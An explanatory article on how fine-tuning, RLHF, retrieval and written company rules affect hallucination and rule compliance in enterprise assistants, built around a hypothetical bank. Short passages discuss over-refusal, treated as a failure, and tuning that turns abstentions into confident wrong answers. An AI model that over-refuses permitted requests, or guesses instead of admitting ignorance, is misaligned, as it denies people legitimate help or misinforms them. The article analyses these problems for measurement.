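# Fine-tuning, human feedback and company rules: making enterprise language models hallucinate less and stay compliant

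## What the three methods do and which problems they are meant to solve

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that might come next and picking one. Companies now use such models in the chat windows on their websites and in the tools their staff use, and most want a model that doesn't invent facts and keeps to the company's rules. Vendors offer three methods for achieving this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards answers that people preferred in comparisons. The third method is a list of rules written for the deployment, which the company can put into the model's instructions, separate checking software, or the training.

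How well these methods work is an open question even at the laboratories. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model is more accurate overall than its predecessor but hallucinates factual claims slightly more. Both can be true because a model can also abstain from a hard question, either by saying "I don't know" or by passing the question on. A model that abstains less can give more right answers and also more wrong ones.

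Suppose a mid-sized retail bank puts an assistant on its website and in its app. Customers send it about 10,000 questions a day on current accounts, savings, cards and loans. The assistant can read the bank's product terms, fee schedule and help pages, and it can pass a customer to a member of staff. It cannot see balances or move money. Under rules written by the bank's compliance department, it may explain published products, rates and terms. It must send complaints and suspected fraud to staff, and it must not recommend investments, discuss competitors or promise that a loan will be approved.

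### From raw text to an assistant

A laboratory built the bank's model. The first and by far the largest step was pretraining, in which the laboratory ran the model over an enormous collection of text and, at each position, adjusted the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but has no particular tendency to answer questions. If someone asks it what the bank charges for card payments abroad, it may well continue with four more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

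In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their OpenAI paper describes a three-step remedy, and people in the field still use that description as the reference.

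The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the team trained the model on about 13,000 prompts. The computation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different. For each example, training raises the probability of every token of the contractor's answer, given the prompt and the answer so far.

Next came the reward model, a second network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yielded between six and thirty-six pairs. The reward model learned from all of these pairs to give each answer a score. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the predicted odds that a person would prefer the first answer. If one reply to a bank customer scores 1.1 points above another, the predicted odds are about three to one, or a 75% chance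 that a rater would pick the higher-scoring reply.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to new prompts, and the reward model scored them without any human labelling. An algorithm then adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

SFT rewards answers that resemble an example, and RLHF rewards answers that people are predicted to prefer, so the only check on truth is the judgement of the people who write and rank the answers. A contractor who doesn't know the facts may prefer a confident answer to a true one. Partly for this reason, laboratories have added successors to RLHF that replace the reward model with a grader, a program or model that scores an answer against a reference or a written standard. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the variant in which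 the grader is ordinary software that matches the final answer for a mathematics problem or runs the code that the model wrote. A bank could use such software to check a quoted fee, but not to check whether a reply is tactful.

Developers still train models in this order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, followed by post-training and fine-tuning to make the model an assistant that acts on the values in a written constitution. A bank that buys "fine-tuning" or "RLHF" is therefore adding another round to a model that has already had a good deal of both.

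### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the documents it was given. These two failures have different causes.

One problem is that the model answers from memory and gets it wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, told it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their explanation starts with pretraining. A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells words, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only get one right if it has seen and retained it. They argue that the share of such facts on which a base model hallucinates should be at least the share that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared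 once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. A bank's fees are the same kind of fact. A model can't infer from other facts that a bank charges 2.75% on card payments abroad, and its training data may contain that figure once, in last year's fee schedule, or never.

In the other kind of failure, the assistant has the right document but its answer departs from it. For example, it quotes the 2.75% fee correctly from the fee schedule, then adds that the bank waives the fee for the first month, although the schedule contains no such waiver. The claim is unsupported even if the bank does offer one on a page the assistant didn't have. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, gives the extreme example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and replies "Paris", its answer is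 factually correct but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

The literature calls the two kinds "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but these terms do more harm than good because authors use them in incompatible ways. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source document and an extrinsic one as one that adds something that can't be verified from it. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues call both of these intrinsic and use "extrinsic" only for statements that conflict with the training data. The invented fee waiver is therefore extrinsic in the survey but intrinsic in *HalluLens*. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) presents these terms alongside another pair that other researchers use: factuality (correctness about the world) and faithfulness (agreement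 with the supplied text).

Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. Bang and colleagues separate it from factual error. They argue that a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but has not hallucinated, since it faithfully reports what it learned. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. The narrower definition makes sense for people building models, because it separates the model's errors from later changes in the world. The broader one suits a company such as the bank better, because a customer who hears last year's fee is misinformed however researchers classify the mistake. The company still has to interpret a "hallucination rate" with care, because the figure means little until one knows which failures it includes.

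The remedies differ too. A model that declines to answer avoids giving a wrong fee from memory, but the customer still doesn't learn the fee. Supplying the fee schedule gives the model the missing fact but doesn't by itself stop it from adding claims that aren't in the schedule.

### Two kinds of compliance

"Compliance" also covers two things. The first is general safety, which means the model must not produce hate speech, incite violence or help with weapons. These limits are much the same for a bank, a hospital and a car maker, and the laboratory trains them into the model before customers use it.

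The second is obedience to company rules, the written list of what an organisation's assistant may, must and must not do. (Many papers call this list a policy, but in reinforcement learning that word means the model itself.) *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing assistants against such lists, includes rules for eight invented organisations. The car maker's assistant must not mention other manufacturers, and the healthcare provider's must not give diagnoses or recommend dosage changes. The assistant for the bank, FinSecure, may give published product terms and rates. Among other things, it must not make comparisons with competitors, carry out transactions, or give any guidance that amounts to an investment recommendation under securities law.

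No laboratory could sensibly train the bank's ban on investment advice into a model for everyone, since the laboratory's next customer may be an investment adviser, so laboratories leave room for businesses to add such rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's document on how its models should behave, separates a small set of hard rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override from a larger set of defaults that developers and users can. The bank's ban is a developer's instruction that narrows what the model would otherwise do, and it should take precedence over a bank customer's request for a share tip.

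Compliance also means answering the requests that the rules allow. An assistant that refused everything would never break a prohibition, but it would be useless. Refusing an allowed request is called over-refusal, and Choi and colleagues count it as a failure, just as they count a forbidden answer.

Accuracy and compliance are separate requirements, and a reply can meet one while failing the other. Suppose a customer with £20,000 in a savings account asks whether to move it into an index fund or an actively managed one. The assistant replies that index funds generally charge lower fees and that most managed funds have done worse than the index over long periods. Both statements are true, but the reply breaks the bank's rule because, as an answer to that question, it steers the customer towards an investment. Suppose instead that the assistant declines to advise, offers to explain the savings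 account, and says that the whole sum is available without notice. This reply breaks none of the rules on the list, but it is false because the product terms require thirty days' notice.

The bank could formally close the gap by adding a rule that the assistant must state only what the documents state, and many companies would be wise to do the same. Testers would still have to check the two separately, because they need the product terms to catch the wrong notice period and the rule list to catch the investment advice. Choi and colleagues use a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct or compliant. They define adherence in terms of the answer and the rules alone, so the false answer about the notice period could pass.

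### What changes the weights and what acts around them

SFT and RLHF both change the model's weights, and the change persists across all later conversations. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model means storing a complete new copy. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains and stores far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021). For a weight matrix *W*, the tuned model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. A matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the size in OpenAI's large 2020 model GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of four, *B* and *A* together hold 98,304, roughly 1,500 times fewer. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

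The saving matters commercially. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would need about 35 terabytes as full copies, but only about 354 gigabytes as one shared model with a hundred small add-ons. LoRA is a way of storing and computing a change to a model, whatever the aim of the training, so a vendor can use it for SFT or reinforcement learning.

Other measures leave the weights alone:

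- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deploying company places before every conversation. The ones that Choi and colleagues wrote give the assistant an identity and a tone, step-by-step instructions, lists of authorised and prohibited topics, and a few sample exchanges.
- Retrieval fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. When a customer asks about card fees, software searches the bank's documents and pastes the matching passage of the fee schedule into the model's input.
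- A filter is a separate classifier that checks requests before the model sees them, or answers before the user does. Choi and colleagues tried one of the first sort: a small model reads each request against the company rules, labels it "allow" or "deny", and stops the denied ones from reaching the assistant.

The safeguards around a model can change a product considerably, even when the model itself stays the same. The two Claude models in Anthropic's September card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 for general use, with extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. It gives vetted organisations Mythos 5.1, which has some of those safeguards relaxed.

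The methods are not fully separate, though. A system prompt is just more input text, so whether the model follows it depends on how earlier training shaped the weights. The same is true of retrieval, since the model can still depart from a fee schedule that is in its input. Only a filter works independently of the main model, and it makes its own errors.

For the bank, the practical difference is often how quickly information can be updated. If the savings rate changes on Monday, someone replaces a document and retrieval picks up the new figure. A rate trained into the weights would need another round of training, and the model might keep giving the old one in the meantime. Red Hat, which sells tools for both approaches, describes tuned-in knowledge as "baked in" and recommends retrieval for information that changes quickly. The behaviour the bank wants from the model changes more slowly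 than its rates, which is the main argument for training that behaviour. The argument against relying on training alone comes from OpenAI, which concedes that no training process can cover every situation that comes up in real use, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. The company treats the model as one of several layers in a product, with monitoring and enforcement around it.

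### Who does what

The bank's assistant usually involves four parties. The laboratory pretrains the base model, gives it general safety training and sets limits that customers cannot remove.

A data firm supplies people to judge and test a model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about forty contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Anthropic uses what it calls data work platforms to find workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model to find weaknesses. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. None of those people were working from a bank's rules. If the bank wants the comparisons to reflect its own standards, it has to write them down for the raters or lend some of its compliance staff to do the rating.

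A cloud or software platform hosts the model and runs SFT or LoRA on examples the customer uploads. It often also sells retrieval and filters, in packages that vary by vendor. Sometimes the laboratory that developed the model also runs the platform.

The bank does the rest of the work. In describing its constitution for Claude, Anthropic distinguishes three sources of instructions, which are Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and the end users. The bank is an operator. It writes the company rules and the system prompt, keeps the documents current, chooses the examples for any tuning, decides which questions go to staff, and tests the result. It also generally has to answer for what the assistant tells customers, whoever trained the model.

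## Deciding whether to train a model at all

Before training anything, the bank should usually try a stronger general model, a better system prompt, and retrieval that gives the model better documents. Staff can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon and replace a document in minutes, and they can undo either change just as fast. A training run needs examples, somebody to check them, and new tests, and the bank has to do much of that again when the vendor retires the underlying model. But prompts and documents do some things badly, and for some companies training is worth the effort.

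### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning for adding facts

The case against training is clearest for facts that change, such as the bank's card fees, savings rates and loan terms. Besides being expensive to update, knowledge stored in a model's weights is hard to trace to a source, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes. When a customer complains about a misquoted fee, the bank's staff can look up the passage that the assistant received and see whether the document or the model was wrong. They can't do that if the model learned the fee in training.

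Training is also a poor way to teach facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2023) tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions about news events too recent to appear in their training data. The models received text about the events through continued pretraining, retrieval, or both. One of them, Mistral 7B, answered 48% of the questions correctly without the text, 50% after training on it, and 59% after training on several paraphrases of it. Retrieval without training raised accuracy to 88%, while retrieval combined with training reached at most 83%. The models had to pick an option, so the results are only indirect evidence of how often a model invents an answer when it is free to decline.

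The gain from paraphrasing suggests that a model trained on one sentence mostly learns to reproduce that sentence, whereas a person who reads once that the bank charges 2.75% abroad can answer the question however a customer words it. *FineTuneBench* (2024) found a similar weakness in five OpenAI and Google models that were trained through the vendors' own tuning services, the kind companies buy, and then tested on questions that differed from the training examples. On average the models got 37% right when the facts were new, such as recent news, and 19% when the facts were revisions, such as updated medical guidelines. A changed savings rate is a revision, and revisions are presumably harder because training has to displace an old answer as well as add a new one. An accuracy of 19% is far too low for a bank to use, though these models date from 2024 and newer ones may learn better.

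Comparisons that include SFT need more care. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that SFT examples are typically question-and-answer pairs, so the model learns the format of the test along with the facts, and a better score could come from either. If the bank tunes a model on 2,000 such pairs and tests it on 200 more by the same writers, the score will probably rise, but it won't show whether the model has learned the fees. A fairer test would ask about the same fees in customers' own words.

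Retrieval is still not reliable, because a model that receives the wrong passage will quote it. In a typical system, software cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. It does the same with the customer's question, finds the closest passages and adds the top few to the model's input. Many systems also match keywords. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as the default for companies whose models must answer from company documents, but warns that it moves the reliability problem from the model to the search software.

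*Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists further problems with private documents that change quickly. Cutting a document into passages can separate a fee from the footnote that exempts students. The top few results may not include everything the answer needs. If the system adds more passages, the model may overlook or misread the one that matters. Even when given the right passage, a model does not always follow it. According to *FineTuneBench*, this is especially true when the passage contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

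A rough calculation can help the bank decide whether to improve its search or train the model. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of the 10,000 questions a day, and the model answers 95% of those correctly. If the model never answers correctly without the passage, it gets 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of all questions right. The other 1,450 go wrong or unanswered: 1,000 because the search missed the passage, and 450 because the model had the passage but didn't answer correctly. Training the model to stick to its documents could reduce the 450. Only better search or better documents can supply the answers to the other 1,000, although a model that detects the missing information can at least abstain.

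Researchers are still trying to put company knowledge inside the model. *Generation-Augmented Generation* describes a method that leaves the base model frozen and gives it private knowledge as a compact numerical input of fixed size, so the system doesn't need to search for passages of text. *RING* (2026) describes a model that learns to look up information internally through reinforcement learning, with a separate component that protects what the model already knew. Both are research prototypes, and the bank has little reason to wait for them to handle a fee schedule that changes every few months.

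### Behaviour, cost and control of data

The better argument for training concerns behaviour, such as the assistant's tone, the layout of its answers, and when it hands a customer to staff. Some of these are easier to show in examples than to describe in instructions. But general models have become much better at following instructions, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require tuning. In 2025 OpenAI had been recommending fine-tuning, comparing a general model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned model to a tailored one.

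OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't give in the email. A developer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, suspected that it wanted to save money. But people outside OpenAI describe the same shift. Sawers cites the consultant Rinat Abdullin, who thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, slow and risky compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI, says a few specialist companies train models continuously with their own machine-learning teams, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around the model. The bank is plainly in the second group. OpenAI's reason also covers only instructions and formats. A newer model still lacks information about the bank's fees, but fine-tuning was never a good way to add it.

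Companies that still sell tuning give similar advice. Microsoft (2026) tells customers to measure the untuned model on 10 to 100 examples and improve the system prompt as far as they can before they train. It recommends prompts or SFT for tone. For business rules that a grader can check, it recommends reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the grader scores the model's answers during training. The bank's rule that suspected fraud must go to staff would suit a grader, because software can check whether the assistant passed the customer on. It is much harder to score whether a reply to a bereaved customer was kind enough.

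The computing cost of training is often small. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges by the number of tokens processed. If the bank trains the model on 5,000 examples of 600 tokens each and goes through them three times, the model processes 9 million tokens. By comparison, a 3,000-token system prompt repeated for 10,000 questions a day uses 30 million tokens daily. If tuning let the bank cut the prompt to 500 tokens, it would save 25 million tokens a day.

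The saving is smaller than it looks, because vendors often charge less for text that repeats from one request to the next, and the bank would probably want to keep its rules in the prompt anyway in case the training didn't fully work. The larger cost is labour. At ten minutes each, 5,000 examples take more than 800 hours to write and check. TELUS Digital's *Fine-tuning large language models* suggests 1,000 to 10,000 examples for cheaper methods of tuning and 10,000 to 100,000 for full fine-tuning. TELUS Digital sells this kind of data work, so its figures may be high, but they give a rough idea of how much work is involved.

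The financial case for training is stronger when it lets a company replace a large model with a small one. Amazon argues that AI agents spend much of their time on routine tasks, such as checking calendars and searching documents, which don't need an expensive model. Microsoft reports that Docusign, which manages contracts and signatures, used tuned models to more than halve its cost per document and double its processing speed. A company that puts a huge number of similar documents through the same few steps can recover the cost of training quickly. The bank would gain much less because it gets only 10,000 questions a day, on everything from lost cards to mortgage terms.

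The best training data would be real customer conversations, but *You probably don’t want to fine-tune* (2026) points out that a company needs consent to train on them and probably doesn't have it. Even with consent, a model can memorise pieces of its training data and repeat them to somebody else. Vendors make these problems easy to overlook. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* presents training directly on stored logs of past requests as a convenience, and promises that the data stays private and inside AWS. The bank still has to work out whether it may use the data, and whether the tuned model might tell one customer something about another. It could have staff write invented conversations instead, which are safer but less realistic. Retrieval over published product terms avoids these problems almost entirely, and if a document turns out to contain something private,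 the bank can delete it.

### What vendors will still tune

If the bank has never tuned an OpenAI model, it can no longer start. OpenAI closed tuning to organisations that had not used it before on 7 May 2026, and to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days on 2 July. It will stop accepting new jobs from the rest on 6 January 2027. Tuned models keep running only as long as their base models do. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported that OpenAI shut off seventeen models on 23 October 2026, along with their tuned versions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions follow on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the result for only about a week. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the 14 January shutdown, although the page announcing it sets a minimum of six months for generally available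 models unless safety or compliance calls for less.

Providers retire untuned models too. OpenAI will shut off the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its version name. But a company that relies on a prompt can try it on the replacement and fix what breaks, whereas tuned weights don't transfer. LoRA's small matrices, for example, are corrections to one particular set of weights and are useless when added to another. The bank can reuse its examples and tests with the next model, and it should keep both in its own files. OpenAI set 30 November as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard, so customers who kept their tests there have had to move them as well.

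Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own schedule. It will accept training jobs on GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and run the tuned versions until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI stops. Existing customers can also go on training GPT-4o, according to Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), and the tuned versions will run until 31 March 2027. Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and since May 2026 on GPT-5 with restricted access, according to its developer blog. At its Ignite conference in 2025, Microsoft added open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral.

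Amazon has been expanding its fine-tuning services while OpenAI withdraws. In December 2025 it added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock, its service for running Amazon's and other companies' models, at first only for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In February it added support for Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). In March it added reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 more models on SageMaker, its platform for companies that want closer control of training (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). SageMaker customers can also use SFT or train on preferences.

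Open-weight models are the best protection against retirement, because the bank can keep a copy and run it for as long as it likes, provided it has the machines and the people to run them. If a cloud company hosts the model instead, that company can still withdraw it. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists several of Meta's open-weight Llama models as scheduled for removal from Bedrock in March 2027.

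Anthropic's Claude has become hard to tune. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (November 2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. The model on offer was Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest. AWS stopped accepting new tuning jobs for it in its main regions in March 2026 and shut the model off there in September. AWS's current list for reinforcement fine-tuning includes no Claude models. Sawers still listed Claude on Bedrock as an option in May 2026, so a buyer should check such lists against the vendor's own pages. In the same article, Sawers lists Gemini tuning through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The bank would want Google to confirm which versions can be tuned and how long they will stay available.

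Data firms such as TELUS Digital sell example answers and rankings of a model's replies. The bank can reuse that data with later models if the contract lets it keep the data.

### How to read a vendor's figures

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) promises "66% accuracy gains on average over base models". This is Amazon's main figure for the new service, and it is typical of what a bank will hear in a sales meeting. The announcement doesn't name the task or test set, or give the starting score. It also refers to "base models" in the plural, although customers could tune only one model at the time.

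It's also unclear whether the 66% gain is relative or absolute. A relative gain of 66% would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 83%, but from 20% to only 33%. A gain of 66 percentage points would mean the untuned models averaged 34% or less. An assistant that already works fairly well couldn't improve that much in either sense. If the bank's assistant answers 80% of its test questions correctly, it can gain at most 20 points, or 25% in relative terms.

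The wording has since weakened. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, in the product documentation, gives the figure as "up to 66% on average", which is unclear because an average isn't a maximum. AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide from April 2026, gives it as "up to 66%", and a single good result is enough to make that true.

The guide describes in some detail one run in which AWS trained a model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The average reward on the training problems rose from about 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9, and the reward on problems held back for testing levelled off at about 0.88. The test on unseen problems makes the improvement more convincing. But the run did not measure hallucination, and every problem had a numerical answer that software could check, which is rarely true of customers' questions.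 In the simplest scoring that the guide describes, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. An admission of ignorance would presumably earn 0 too, so the model would lose nothing by guessing.

Amazon also quotes a Salesforce executive on an accuracy improvement of "up to 73%" for his company's own requirements, but AWS ran the benchmark and again compared the tuned model with the base model. Amazon's figures don't compare a tuned small model with the bank's real alternative, which is a larger model with a good prompt and the fee schedule in its input. Amazon is more careful in its documentation than in its advertising. There it tells customers to test the untuned model first, and says that tuning may be unnecessary if the model already earns more than 95% of the available reward.

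TELUS Digital describes SFT as "significantly reducing instances of errors like hallucinations and toxic content", without giving a figure, task or comparison. That could well be true of a base model, but a bank buys a finished assistant, and further SFT can make hallucination worse if the examples teach the model to state facts it doesn't know. The company also doesn't say whether the hallucinations were errors from memory or departures from a supplied document. It does acknowledge that nobody can yet eliminate hallucinations entirely.

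Even an accuracy figure with a proper test behind it can conceal a rise in false statements. Suppose a vendor tunes the bank's assistant and tests it on the same 1,000 questions before and after, with these results:

| Result | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers | 620 | 780 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 220 |
| Abstentions | 300 | 0 |

Accuracy has risen from 62% to 78%, which the vendor can truthfully advertise as a relative gain of 26%, but wrong answers have nearly tripled. At 10,000 questions a day, customers would get 2,200 wrong answers instead of 800. The old assistant was right 89% of the time when it answered (620 out of 700), while the new one, which answers every question, is right 78% of the time. Claude Opus 5 showed a milder version of this pattern.

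Whether the bank should accept the change depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If the other 700 results stayed the same, tuning turned 300 abstentions into 160 right answers and 140 wrong ones. With one point for a right answer and zero for an abstention, the change is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 160/140, or about 1.14 points. That might be reasonable for questions about branch opening hours, since a customer who would otherwise have waited for a member of staff loses little from an occasional mistake. For loan terms the bank would surely set the penalty several times higher, so it should keep the old assistant for those questions. A vendor that has run the test already has the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and the bank should ask for them.

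## Writing the rules and measuring the starting point

A vendor's before-and-after counts come from the vendor's own test. To judge a change to its assistant, the bank needs the same counts for its current assistant, so before changing anything it should ask that assistant a fixed set of test questions and keep the answers. Facts are fairly easy to test because the right answers are in the fee schedule. Compliance is harder to test because two careful people can disagree about whether an answer broke a company rule.

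### Turning a rule into a test

The rule "Do not give medical advice" is hard to test because it leaves unclear when it applies and whether it covers a diabetic customer who asks a food company about a lunch. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as an example and divides every rule into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the answer it governs) and an effect (what it requires or forbids). For the medical rule, the trigger is a question about health, the scope is any medical recommendation in the answer, and the effect is to forbid that recommendation. A second rule lets the assistant describe ingredients and nutrition when a customer asks about a product. The assistant should therefore tell the diabetic customer how much sugar the lunch contains, but not whether it is safe for them to eat.

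A rule can permit or prohibit something, require information to be disclosed or withheld, require a step such as an identity check first, or route the customer elsewhere. These six effects covered about 99% of the 14,309 rule clauses that Liu and colleagues used to develop the scheme. The exceptions included record-keeping duties and presentation requirements.

Two of the bank's rules might look like this:

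| Original rule | Trigger | Scope | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant may explain published products, rates and terms | The customer asks about a product the bank sells | Statements about that product's published terms | Permit |
| The assistant must not recommend investments | The customer asks, or hints at asking, what to do with money | Any statement that an investment, or a type of investment, is better or would suit the customer, including general facts that point that way | Prohibit |

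Both rules apply when a customer asks, "How much notice do I have to give to take out my £20,000, and would it do better in an index fund?" Before it sees any answers, the bank can write down that a good one must give the thirty days' notice and must not say or imply that the fund is the better choice. Liu and colleagues call such a note a handling contract. An assistant fails the test if it refuses the whole request or answers all of it. The bank needs plenty of these mixed requests, because nearly half of the 1,000 real conversations that Liu and colleagues examined involved more than one rule.

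Writing rules this way also exposes gaps. Suppose a customer reports a payment in Lisbon that she didn't make and asks in the same message what the bank charges for card payments abroad. The fraud rule requires the assistant to refer her to staff, but no rule on the bank's list covers whether it should answer the fee question first. Either choice is defensible, but the compliance department should make it before testing starts so that everyone marking the answers uses the same standard.

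Some rules can't be tested in a conversation. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including AI companies' specifications for their own models and financial conduct rules. A panel of three language models classified each obligation by whether an assistant could keep or break it in a single response, and by majority vote only 489 qualified. The share was 68% for the AI companies' specifications but 25% for the conduct rules, because regulations mostly bind firms. If the bank has to resolve complaints within eight weeks, a chat transcript can show whether the assistant passed a complaint to staff, but not whether staff met the deadline.

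Rhodes and Singer also found that models tend to drop qualifiers when they restate rules. A human expert judged 95% of the restatements faithful, but the missing qualifiers made the tests stricter than the original rules and so overstated violations. If the bank's ban on discussing competitors has an exception for customers moving an account from another bank, the test has to include that exception.

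### How much the wording matters

A study of contract review offers some evidence that clearer rules help a model apply them. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), from Fujitsu Research India, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 95 guidelines from a company's internal playbook and five of its non-disclosure agreements. The model had to decide whether each contract complied with each guideline, and the company's legal team verified the answer key for all 475 decisions. GPT-4.1 was right 76.1% of the time with the guidelines as the company had written them, 82.0% with tightened versions, and 84.4% with the two versions together.

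Tightening a rule meant rewriting it to describe the effect the company wanted to avoid, rather than particular words. In Malik and colleagues' worked example, the company objects to contracts that treat all information as confidential, whether or not it is marked that way. The first draft of the rule covered written information without a required marking and spoken information without written confirmation. The tightened rule also covered synonyms, such as "legend" for "marking", and contracts that explicitly waive the marking requirement.

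The largest gain came from having ordinary logic software, instead of the language model, make the final decision. The full PolicyGuard system breaks each rule into small true-or-false questions. For a rule that spoken information needs written confirmation within ten days, the model answers whether the clause covers spoken information, whether it requires written confirmation, and whether the deadline is ten days or less. The software then combines the answers. If the contract allows thirty days, it reports a violation. This system was right 93.4% of the time.

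Most of the contracts complied with most of the guidelines, so a program that always answered "compliant" would have been 86.5% accurate, higher than every version of the prompt, without finding a single violation. Vendors seldom provide this comparison. GPT-4.1 with the original guidelines found between 57% and 82% of the violations, depending on the contract, but at least half of its alarms were false, and on one contract more than four in five were. The full system raised far fewer false alarms.

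The gains may not carry over to a bank's chat window. Malik and colleagues tested one company's playbook, and the text of a contract is fixed, whereas customers phrase things however they like. Still, the method takes little work to try. The bank can replace the question of whether an answer "recommends an investment" with three questions for the judge model: whether the answer mentions a type of investment, whether it describes that type as better than another, and whether the customer had asked what to do.

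Checking customers' requests looks even harder than checking documents. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, VMware Research, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with nine rules for a technology firm and 225 requests, slightly more than half of which comply. A model must decide whether each request complies and, if it doesn't, name the rule it breaks. Many of the compliant requests come close to breaking a rule. For example, one rule forbids asking for session cookies or temporary session files, while one permitted request asks to store some working files temporarily.

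The best of six open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, got 55.11% right. It named the correct rule for 59 of the roughly 105 violations, named wrong rules for 38 and missed 8. If naming a wrong rule still counts as catching a violation, it caught over 90% of them, but it also flagged 55 of the roughly 120 permitted requests, nearly half. Google's tiny Gemma 3 1B came close, with 53.33%, by approving almost everything. It correctly identified two violations, which shows again how little an accuracy figure can mean. A company might run these models on its own machines, but the strongest commercial models may do much better.

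### The measures

For factual questions the bank needs three rates with the same denominator:

- **Accuracy** is right answers divided by all questions.
- **Hallucination rate** is wrong answers divided by all questions, where "wrong" includes claims that the supplied documents don't support.
- **Abstention rate** is abstentions divided by all questions.

Every answer falls into one of these groups, so the rates sum to 100%. In the earlier example of a vendor's test, they were 62%, 8% and 30% before tuning. To put every answer in one group, the bank has to decide in advance how to count answers that are partly right. If the assistant says a fee is "about 3%" when it is 2.75%, the bank would be wise to count that as wrong.

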